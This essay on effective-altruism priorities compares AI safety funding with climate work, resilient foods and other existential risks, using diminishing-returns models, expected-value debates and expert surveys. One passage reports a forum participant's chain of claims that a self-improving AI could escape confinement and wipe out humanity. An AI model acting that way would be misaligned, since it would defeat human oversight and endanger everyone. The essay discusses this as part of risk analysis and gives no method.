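Donors usually pay for the best opportunities first, so the thousandth grant in a field tends to achieve less than the tenth. A common way of modelling this is to assume that every doubling of a field's budget solves the same share of its problem. The benefit of extra money is then:

gain = size of the problem × share solved per doubling × log₂(1 + extra money / present budget)

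Suppose, contrary to Yudkowsky, that climate change is ten times as important as AI risk, so that solving it entirely is worth 100,000 points and solving AI risk is worth 10,000. Donors give $10 billion a year to climate work and $100 million to AI safety, and each doubling of funding solves 5% of either problem. An extra $10 million for climate work is then worth 100,000 × 0.05 × log₂(1.001), or about 7 points. The same money is worth about 69 points in AI safety, nearly ten times as much.

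| AI safety budget | Gain from $10 million for climate | Gain from $10 million for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7 | 69 |
| $600 million | 7 | 12 |
| $1 billion | 7 | 7 |
| $5 billion | 7 | 1.4 |

AI safety loses most of its advantage if its budget grows by $500 million, as it might if OpenAI's foundation spent a tenth of its commitment on the field. At $1 billion, an extra dollar does equal good in either cause, and beyond that it does more good on the larger problem. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky in 2011 could therefore disagree with him later without changing their mind about how dangerous either problem is.

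This comparison depends on the assumption that doubling the money spent on either problem solves 5% of it. If doubling the money for AI safety solved only 0.5% of that problem, the extra $10 million would be worth 6.9 points, slightly less than in climate work. This was roughly Baez's position in 2012, when he saw no sign of human-level AI and therefore little for a safety researcher to study. In 2010, multifoliaterose had made the general point that people may ignore a problem because they can do nothing about it. For example, people rightly spend nothing on stopping a nearby star from exploding.

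It matters why a problem is neglected. One LessWrong commenter thought people avoided AI risk because working on it made them look like weirdos, while environmental work was normal. If embarrassment kept people away, there were probably good opportunities that nobody had taken, but there were probably few if people had looked and found nothing useful to do. Both reasons were partly true in 2011. Now that governments fund the research, the embarrassment has mostly gone, and researchers have real systems to test. AI safety is much less neglected than it was, but it is probably also easier to make progress on.

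The formula is also unreliable for very small fields, where it makes the first few dollars look almost infinitely valuable. A lone researcher with no colleagues to find mistakes may achieve less than the tenth or twentieth person to join. Returns can therefore rise before they fall, as they may have in AI safety when very few people worked on it.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

multifoliaterose complained in 2010 that nobody had compared AI with other existential risks quantitatively. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues later did so for one alternative, in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes Compared to Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (2022). Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an abrupt change of climate had ruined ordinary harvests. Some, such as mushrooms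 grown on wood or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, need no sunlight at all. The money would pay for research and planning, so that governments could expand production quickly after a disaster.

The model starts with the probability of an agricultural catastrophe, either a full nuclear war or something milder that cuts the world's food supply by about a tenth. It then estimates how much such an event would damage humanity's long-term future, for example through a collapse without recovery, and how much of that damage preparation would prevent, and at what cost. For AI safety, the team adapted an existing model of how much further spending would reduce the risk from AI. All these inputs are very uncertain, so the team gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from every range, works out which cause does more good per dollar, and repeats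 this thousands of times.

They built two versions, one drawing partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes and the other on the judgement of one team member. They also looked at two amounts of spending, since the best projects would be funded first.

| Source of the inputs | Confidence that resilient foods beat AI safety: next dollar | The same: 100 millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
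| Partly a survey of researchers | About 99% | About 86% |
| One team member | About 99% | About 95% |

To reverse the result, Denkenberger and his colleagues had to move the three to five most important inputs together to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. They still warned that their overall confidence was much lower than these percentages, because nobody can model the long-term course of civilisation well. A simulation can only test the ranges it is given. Denkenberger also helped to found ALLFED, a resilient-foods charity. That is no reason to reject the model, but the second version in particular depends on a team member's opinion.

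The result is quite sensitive to the expected date of superintelligence, which has changed since 2022. For a rough calculation with the two-factor model, suppose that the yearly chance of an agricultural catastrophe is 0.3%, that 5% of such catastrophes would permanently end advanced research, and that $100 million of preparation would prevent a fifth of those permanent losses. If superintelligence is fifty years away, the chance of a catastrophe before then is about 14%, so preparation lowers *q*, the chance of a permanent end to research, by 0.14 percentage points. If AI has an even chance of turning out safe, that adds 0.07 points to the chance of a good outcome. If superintelligence is twelve years away, preparation adds only about 0.018 points.

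With a twelve-year wait, $100 million for AI safety would have to raise the chance of safe AI by only about 0.018 points to do as much good as food preparation. Nobody has measured what such a sum achieves, though it is as large as the whole field's yearly donations in the earlier example. If it achieves almost nothing, food preparation is the better use of the money. These inputs are invented, but a fourfold change from the date alone is large enough that the 2022 percentages should not decide where a donor gives in 2026.

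The model also supports climate policy less than it might seem to. It covers abrupt climate change, but the remedy is emergency food, which would help just as much after a nuclear war. Someone worried about collapse before superintelligence might do more good with a cheap plan for feeding people than with another donation towards cutting emissions. The foreclosure argument is a case for working on "near-term threats" as if they were a single cause, but the opportunities within that group differ enormously.

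### Risks that could come early

Denkenberger's team advised spending most of the money for resilient foods within a few years, because a catastrophe could happen at any time. In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, had argued more generally that people should, all else equal, prefer to work on risks that might come early. He reasoned that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, and that more people will probably work on it later. Because extra work brings diminishing returns, one more person now adds more against a danger that comes soon, when few others have worked on it, than against one that comes after many others have had time to deal with it.

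McAleese's estimate can show how large this effect might be. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety this year and that the field grows by 20% a year. If superintelligence arrives in five years, the field will have done about 7,400 person-years of work by then. If it arrives in twenty-five, the total will be about 472,000. If each doubling of the total is equally useful, one more person-year is worth about 63 times as much in the early case as in the late one. Planning for the early case would make sense even if it had only a 5% chance, because its expected value would be about 3.2 (0.05 × 63), compared with 0.95 (0.95 × 1) for the late case.

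Cotton-Barratt thought that people might be investing too little in preparing for AI arriving soon. He considered an early arrival relatively unlikely, but there would be no second chance to prepare. Ord's essay on timing, written a year earlier, had recommended building up the movement first and leaving most specific research until later. The advice differs mainly because Ord was considering a wait of 25 to 35 years. A programme for training new researchers is an excellent investment over that period, but it would be nearly worthless if AI were only two years away.

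Cotton-Barratt's argument for giving extra weight to nearer threats lends some support to Baez's position in 2011, when an engineered plague or a nuclear war could have come within a few years and AI probably could not. Christiano now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, so AI deserves at least as much extra weight as those threats. Nuclear war still deserves it too, since it could happen tomorrow.

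Climate change fits the argument less well. Its worst effects are decades away, and many people will work on them in the meantime, so a donor today has reason to leave some of the work to others. That makes sense for sea walls, which engineers can build later, but much less for cutting emissions, because carbon dioxide accumulates and removing it in 2060 will take an enormous amount of energy.

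## Whether small chances of vast outcomes should decide the matter

If $100 million raises the chance of safe AI by 0.018 percentage points, the break-even figure in the comparison with food preparation, a donor who gives $1,000 of it raises that chance by about two in a billion. Most people would ignore odds that small. Some supporters of work on existential risk reply that humanity's future could be so large that even a tiny chance of saving it is worth more than a large and certain benefit now.

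### How a one-in-a-million chance can win

This reply relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation can either save a million lives for certain or raise the chance of a long future for humanity by one in a million. If Earth has a constant population of a billion for the next billion years, and each person lives for a century, the future contains 10¹⁶ lives. The expected value of the second option is then 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives, 10,000 times as many as the foundation could save for certain. But by choosing it, the foundation would give up a million lives for a one-in-a-million chance of making any difference.

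| Increase in the chance of a long future | Expected lives | Compared with a million lives for certain |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10 billion | 10,000 times as good |
| One in ten billion | 1 million | Equally good |
| One in a trillion | 10,000 | A hundredth as good |

The ranking reverses when a project's chance of saving the future is one in ten billion, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell whether a given project's chance is above or below that. A project may even do more harm than good, because safety researchers sometimes speed up dangerous AI, as Soares feared. If a project has a 1.0-in-a-million chance of saving the future and a 1.1-in-a-million chance of ruining it, the foundation loses a billion expected lives by funding it.

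The possible size of the future also gives less reason to prioritize AI than it may seem to. One commenter on *What To Do* noted that, for anyone who adds up future lives, nuclear war followed by a permanent collapse, or an engineered pandemic, would also put the whole future at stake. The 10¹⁶ lives therefore appear on both sides of the comparison between AI and collapse, and cancel out. They explain why Yudkowsky cared much more about human survival than about how many other species survive, but they don't show which threat to human survival people should work on.

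### Egan's accusation and Yudkowsky's two thresholds

In 2011 the novelist Greg Egan attacked this way of reasoning on Baez's blog. He accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of choosing to "contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjusting the figures until their own pet projects ranked first. In a later comment he said that all of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI, and the counter-arguments, were appeals to intuition. He saw no reason why other people should accept Yudkowsky's probabilities just because nobody could rigorously prove them wrong. Baez agreed with the mathematical part of the complaint, calling the multiplication of a very large harm or benefit by a very small probability "a highly unstable way to make decisions".

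They were right about the instability, as the table shows. Egan's charge about motives is weaker, because he had no evidence that anyone had adjusted figures to get the desired answer. His "immensely unlikely" is also a probability estimate, and he gave no calculation for it. LessWrong commenters traced his confidence to an idea in his fiction, that all minds face the same basic computing limits. One replied that even if this were true, machines could still think millions of times faster than people and copy themselves.

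Yudkowsky thought the chance that badly made AI would wipe people out was "easily larger than 10%", so his reply to Egan did not depend on tiny odds. If someone could make a good case that the chance was below 1%, he would drop AI "until everything more realistic has been handled". He would then have turned to other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology, rather than to global warming.

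He had given his colleagues similar advice. In the comments on *People neglect small probability events*, he said he kept telling people at the Singularity Institute never to answer "AI risks are small" with "a small probability is still worth addressing". That answer sounds like an attempt to end debate about the probability, and people tend to use it when their argument is weak. He wanted them to dispute the claim, since he put existential risk from AI above 5%.

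The 10% figure counters Egan's charge that the scenario was far-fetched, but it is the chance of a disaster. The chance that one more donor prevents the disaster is still tiny. That need not be a problem, because a donor can calculate it by dividing a larger number that has some support. If a $100 million programme cut the risk from 10% to 9.98%, each $1,000 would cut it by two in a billion, just as each taxpayer buys a tiny share of a flood barrier. People can usefully argue about whether the whole programme would work, but not about a figure of two in a billion that somebody made up.

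Yudkowsky did not show how he had reached 10%. A LessWrong member listed four possible readings of his statement, from "the odds are easily larger than 10%" down to "there is a compelling argument that they are at least 1%", and asked for calculations to support even the weakest. The member also asked what period the estimate covered. A 10% risk over fifty years would justify a very different amount of effort from the same risk over five hundred.

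Another participant tried to supply the reasoning as a chain of five claims. If civilisation lasts, people will eventually write a self-modifying program of human-level intelligence. It will improve until nobody can predict its actions in detail. It could escape any confinement, and it could then wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to. Finally, a computer told to kill people would try. The participant could not imagine anyone rationally putting their combined probability below 12%.

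If five steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 63% for a combined probability of 10%, or about 40% for a combined probability of 1%. Two people who differ that modestly on each step would therefore reach Yudkowsky's two thresholds, and one would treat AI as an emergency while the other dropped it. The fifth claim also omits the most disputed step, whether a machine would kill people without being told to. A third participant offered to bet against Yudkowsky's 10% at odds of 1,000 to 1, but the offer was safe because nobody would be alive to collect if the catastrophe happened.

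### Baez and the meaning of utility

Baez also avoided long shots because he was "pretty risk-averse". He said so when a reader asked him which charity he would choose if he had $100,000 to give away. In his answer, reproduced in *John Baez on Charity*, he picked the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières because it seemed to accomplish what it set out to do. He granted that some riskier charity probably had a higher expected value, but said it would take him a while to find one he trusted. He also argued that people should not always maximise expected utility if they live only once. Averages matter to someone who makes the same small bet again and again, but caution may be wise with a large bet that nobody can repeat.

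LessWrong commenters thought he had misunderstood the word "utility". They cited a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns a person choosing among gambles. It has four conditions:

- The person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
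- Someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when each is one prize in an otherwise identical gamble.

If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a scale, called utility, on which that person always picks the option with the highest average. The scale comes from those preferences and doesn't have to rise in proportion to money or lives, so it already includes any dislike of risk.

For example, suppose one charity will certainly save 100 lives and another has a 1% chance of saving 40,000. The second saves 400 on average. But if a donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the first charity scores √100 = 10 and the second scores 0.01 × √40,000 = 2, so a donor maximising expected utility picks the safe charity. If the donor faced the same choice for a thousand such pairs at once, the safe charities would score 316 and the risky ones about 620, so the donor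 would pick the risky ones. Expected utility theory therefore allows the pattern Baez described, caution about a single bet and reliance on averages for repeated ones, although he thought he was rejecting the theory.

It is less clear that an altruist should have a scale like that. A commenter on *People neglect small probability events* defended it by noting that two million dollars need not be worth twice as much to a person as one million. Another replied that a life should count the same whoever saves it. In that case the curve applies to the total number of people alive, not the number one donor saves. With about eight billion people in the world, 40,000 more or fewer is too small a change for the curve to matter, and the risky charity is again about four times as good. Baez's caution makes much more sense for someone who wants their own gift to achieve something than for someone who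 only wants the world to go well.

Diminishing returns matter when the possible future is vast. If utility is the square root of the total number of lives, the foundation's one-in-a-million chance is about 18 times as good as saving a million people for certain, compared with 10,000 times if utility is proportional to lives. Reversing the ranking would require an even more cautious scale, such as one with an upper limit.

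In the LessWrong discussion of his *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, Baez admitted that he had put his point about risk badly. He meant that one person might choose a tiny chance of a very large benefit, such as by working on Friendly AI, and another a high chance of a small one, such as by teaching mathematics, without either being irrational. He also argued that the theorem did not cover such choices, because people make many important decisions only once, from options they have no time to list, let alone rank. He thought this was especially true of career changes.

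Baez's critic answered that an option Baez had never thought of should not affect his choice between two that he knew, and asked how he could justify picking one of two options if he could not rank them. The first point is right, but the second is too strict, because someone who can't rank two careers still has to take one and need not claim that it is better. Baez was also right that two rational people can choose differently, since the theorem requires consistency but does not specify their utilities. He was wrong only to think that the theorem does not apply to a choice made once.

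*On expected utility, part 2*, a later essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that it is sometimes worth making a choice that will probably fail and never come up again. In its example, 1,000 people are in danger, and a rescuer who will face the choice only once can either save one of them at random or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.1% chance of survival under the first plan and a 1% chance under the second, so all 1,000 would ask for the gamble, although it will almost certainly fail.

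### Pascal's mugging and Karnofsky's adjustment

But a 1% chance is large compared with the odds in some other cases. In one, which Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. The stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile, however unlikely the threat is. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite cost.

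The problem arises without a mugger too. In the interview *Christian Tarsney on future bias*, the philosopher Tarsney imagines a choice between a guarantee of a trillion happy lives and a gamble that will almost certainly produce a trillion miserable ones. The gamble has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of letting the chooser create any finite number of happy people. Someone who maximises the expected number of happy people must take the gamble if that number is large enough.

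Some people had made a version of this argument for the Singularity Institute, saying that it deserved support even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. In an interview with the Institute, GiveWell called that a Pascal's mugging and refused to endorse the project unless it had a credible team and a workable approach. In August 2011, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out a general objection in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*.

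Karnofsky wanted donors to pull each rough estimate of a charity's impact towards a prior, meaning what they would have expected beforehand. His first example was a pair of restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second, because three reviews are weak evidence. A beer-rating site he cited handles this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

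He then applied this to enormous claims. Suppose that the value of a person's actions usually falls within about one unit of zero, so the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates that an action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. Under a bell curve, each figure gets a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which gives:

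adjusted value = (0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) / (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* / (*X*² + 1)

| Claimed value | With a fixed 99.99% discount | With Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A donor who assumes that an estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless may feel cautious, but a big enough claim will still outweigh that discount. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, once a claim passes one unit, making it bigger makes it count for less, so the mugger in Pascal's Mugging gains nothing by threatening more people.

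This depends heavily on using a bell curve and on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 units regardless of the claim's size, the adjusted value would be *X*/101, and larger claims would win again. Toby Ord agreed in the comments that donors should adjust rough estimates, but thought neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version suited a mugging. Yudkowsky objected to one of Karnofsky's charts, in which a prior centred on 0 and an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, produced a compromise of 5. Under those assumptions, a gap that large would occur in about one in a trillion cases. He thought anyone who saw such a gap should suspect a mistake in one of the two figures rather than settle for the midpoint.

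Karnofsky called himself risk-neutral in giving and did not reject expected value as a goal. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, explained the position in the comments. He thought maximising expected value might be the right aim in theory, but that explicit calculations were usually too hard to do well, so rules of thumb and intuition were often more reliable.

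Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He said that people who couldn't argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact shouldn't bother, and he denied multiplying small probabilities by large values anywhere in his strategy. He also thought that any sensible plan for the world's charity would spend at least $10 million a year on Friendly AI. His disagreement with Karnofsky was therefore about how good the evidence was. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety.

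Karnofsky's objection doesn't especially favor the climate side, because it also applies to the foreclosure argument. That argument multiplies the value of the whole future by a series of guesses (that warming leads to collapse, that the survivors never recover, that AI would otherwise have gone well). For a donor who distrusts such estimates, the climate work that holds up best is work with measurable benefits, such as protecting the elderly from heatwaves.

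### Thorstad on risks that never end

Even if Yudkowsky could prove his 10% figure, a different problem would remain. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that, contrary to the usual assumption, reducing danger is often less important in a more dangerous world, because such a world has a shorter expected future.

His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*:

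value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Removing only this century's risk lets people reach the next century, where they face the same odds again, so the benefit is never more than the value of one century, however high or low the risk is. Even cutting a 20% risk by 90% in every century to come would be worth only 45 centuries.

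Reducing risk can have enormous value if the danger is high now but will soon fall for good. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should work hard to survive until Monday. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would have almost no chance of surviving and would do better to enjoy the time left.

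Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The cut is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, but only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts fifty centuries.

The usual starting values in the two-factor model are 2% for *q* (the chance of a permanent end to research) and 50% for *s* (the chance of safe AI). Once safe AI exists, the value of the future equals the number of centuries in Thorstad's formula.

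| Risk per century after safe AI | Value of the future, in centuries | One point on *s* | One point off *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9.8 | 5.0 |

Thorstad's result weakens the case for both sides equally. Work on AI is about twice as valuable as work against collapse in every row, but both are worth 250 times less in the first row than in the last. A policy that made the present century 5% better would be worth 0.05 centuries. In the first row, that is more than the value of raising the chance of safe AI by one percentage point, so ordinary benefits such as cleaner air and fewer floods could decide where the money should go, though they hardly count in the last row.

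Supporters of AI work can answer that Friendly AI would reduce the risk. This reduction, which multifoliaterose treated as a bonus in 2010, then becomes essential to the case for astronomical stakes. It is also essential to the foreclosure argument, if the reason for preventing a collapse is to keep that safe future possible. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism*, suggested that arguments for a time of perils that don't appeal to AI were too weak. He left the AI argument out of *High risk, low reward* because it raised too many questions for one paper.

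He did examine the hope that humanity will become wiser. A more united world, for example, would care more about shared dangers. But some countries already contain over 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people such a country acts for by at most twenty, and the hypothesis needs risk to fall by a far larger factor.

Critics have questioned how high the lasting risk is. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's estimate that a common figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and at 0.01% about 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect the average, 5,500 years. That corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

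A modest chance that the danger will end can account for most of the future's expected value. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01%. The future is then worth about 1,000 centuries on average, and nearly all of that comes from the case in which the risk falls. A 10% chance is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging, but it still needs evidence, and most of that evidence would have to concern what a safe superintelligence could do about the other risks.

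## How the communities ranked the risks, and the charge of distraction

Without such evidence, people in this dispute have ranked the dangers largely by informed guesswork. Researchers and bloggers have collected these guesses since 2008. The results are less one-sided than either camp's reputation suggests, and some of the best-known surveys did not include climate change.

### Two early surveys

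In July 2008, Bostrom's institute gave an informal questionnaire to participants at its Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median estimates of the chance of various disasters before 2100.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
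| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

AI ranked seventh of the eight risks as a cause of a million deaths, but joint first as a cause of extinction. Participants thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but they expected some people to survive most such wars. The median estimate for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, so participants who expected an AI disaster on that scale probably expected it to kill everyone. Nesov made a similar point when he said that people could luck out on the other problems.

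The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%. In 2006 the British government's Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, had assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, or about 9.5% per century.

These answers do not show whether the participants ranked AI above climate change, because Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask about climate change. Several participants added climate disasters or resource shortages themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not say how many people replied.

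In 2011 and 2012, LessWrong's organisers asked readers about the environment as part of a question on which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 responses, and 1,195 people took the 2012 survey.

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% |
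| Ecological or environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% |

Even on a blog that Yudkowsky had started, five out of six people in 2011 chose a risk other than AI. AI and ecological collapse were close to tied, with AI 35 votes ahead that year and 11 behind the next.

The question put AI at a disadvantage, though. In 2011 the median date readers gave for the singularity was 2080, and a quarter said 2150 or later. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2150 could accept every premise of the unavoidable-risk argument and still pick a pandemic. The question also counted disasters from which the survivors might recover, so it did not measure existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

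These readers accepted the climate science. Their median probability that people were causing significant warming was 85% in 2011 and 96% in a smaller survey in 2023. One commenter compared 822 of the 2011 respondents by how long they had been in the community, how much of Yudkowsky's writing they had read and how highly other members rated their posts. The more committed members were more likely to choose AI as the worst danger and were more confident about global warming.

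The research group Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern when it surveyed about 2,500 members of the effective altruism movement in 2019. Global poverty was the most popular single cause, but more involved members tended to rate AI higher and climate change lower.

### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

The most widely quoted comparison comes from Ord's *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. For slow disasters such as warming, he counted the chance of passing the point of no return within the century. He offered these figures as rough best guesses, and treated the harm that warming does by aggravating other dangers separately, as a risk factor. To match AI on his figures, warming would have to add almost ten percentage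 points of risk through wars, bad government and the like.

Ord is one person, and he had spent years among people who worry about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a better test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues described the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The institute recruited 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams for several months and revised their numbers. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

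| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups ranked AI first, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of eight. That agreement is stronger evidence than another high estimate from a transhumanist, because most superforecasters had no particular attachment to the subject. But even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for AI ran from less than one in a million to 37%. Once again, nobody asked for a separate estimate of the risk of extinction from climate change.

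In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had already come due. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on the short-term questions was not correlated with estimates of existential risk. The scores therefore don't show whose estimate of that risk is better, though they weaken any low estimate that depended on AI improving slowly.

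For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. For the next thousand years, however, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics nearly accepted that superintelligence is a danger humanity must eventually get through, but they didn't think it was close. Anyone who agrees with them about the timing has much less reason to hurry.

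### What self-selected samples can show

A community founded out of concern about AI will contain many people who share that concern. Suppose that 1% of the public considers AI the likeliest disaster, and that these people are twenty times as likely as anyone else to join a blog. They would then make up about 17% of its members, almost exactly the share on LessWrong in 2011, even if the blog never changed anyone's mind. Selection could also explain the link between commitment and worry about AI. Long-standing members may have learned something that newcomers had not, or the people who weren't worried may have left.

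In February 2026, 59 people at a closed meeting for leaders in existential risk work agreed to share their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. In 2023, Katja Grace's team asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about such an outcome from AI, and their median was 5%. The questions differ a little, but much of the gap surely comes from who was asked. One critic complained that the meeting's organisers had invited people partly for their views, told them to read memos defending those views, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos.

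The answers about resources are less predictable. Attendees leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI seizing power for itself, and strongly towards spending more to stop people from using AI to seize power. These answers concern the value of additional spending, and someone can consider a danger enormous without wanting to spend more on it.

Polling the general public avoids selection bias, but few respondents have ever had a reason to study extinction risks. When the polling company YouGov asked people in 2023 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI. These results are good evidence of what people fear, which politicians need to know, but poor evidence of what is likely to kill everyone. Surveys of insiders are useful mainly for showing whether insiders agree, and insiders plainly disagree about the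 size of the AI risk.

### Torres and Read on the low ranking of climate change

Critics see a more fundamental problem than the choice of respondents. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the best-known case in a 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, arguing that longtermists rank climate change low because of their ethics. By Torres's account, they care above all about humanity's "potential", which means settling space and filling it with happy minds, many of them in computer simulations. That future could hold so many people that helping even a minute fraction of them can, on this view, outweigh lifting a billion living people out of poverty. Most of the damage from climate change will come in the next few centuries, and on that scale it hardly counts unless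 warming runs out of control.

Torres found the same attitude among donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of this research, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". The investor Peter Thiel said in 2014 that people spent far too much time thinking about climate change and far too little about AI. Torres thought longtermism appealed to rich people because it excused them from worrying about poverty and warming, and even let them feel morally better for ignoring both. Torres also wrote that after a short critique by Torres was published, three colleagues dropped joint projects under pressure from longtermists.

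Torres is right that longtermist ethics gives climate change a lower priority, but AI can rank first even without longtermism. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, or 25 million over a century at that rate. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler counted more causes of death, assumed high emissions, and estimated 83 million deaths by 2100. If AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone this century, as the tournament's experts thought, the expected toll among some eight billion living people is about 240 million. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is about 30 million, which is less than Bressler's figure. A person who cares only about people alive today could therefore rank either danger first, depending on how likely they think an AI disaster is.

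A year later Torres criticised MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on similar grounds in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), which summarised the article as a warning that it is dangerous to claim that climate change is not an existential threat. Torres wrote that nobody could read the longtermist literature "without coming away with a rosy picture of the climate crisis". That goes too far, as a reader showed by quoting the sources Torres had cited. According to one, climate change would put millions of people into poverty and might destabilise society. In another, John Halstead called it one of the most important problems in the world, but thought that AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war needed extra help more because so few people worked on them.

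The philosopher Rupert Read agreed with much of Torres's criticism, but his own argument is about foresight. In The Conversation he wrote that climate breakdown might be a "white swan", an existential threat that everyone can see coming, unlike a "black swan", which nobody expects. Read wants people to think a thousand years ahead, when most of the world's ice may have melted. He objects that a group of technology enthusiasts in rich countries has taken over the word "long-termist" and recommends more of the growth and industry that caused the trouble. He thinks the wisest plan may be to deliberately reduce humanity's technological power, make economies more local, and decide democratically which technologies to develop.

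*Is "longtermism" the cure or the sickness?*, an essay on Read's website, connects this with the work of Luke Kemp, who led the paper *Climate Endgame*. Kemp uses the phrase "agents of doom" for the powerful organisations that produce the largest risks, including militaries, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms. The essay suggests that some longtermists now overlap with these organisations.

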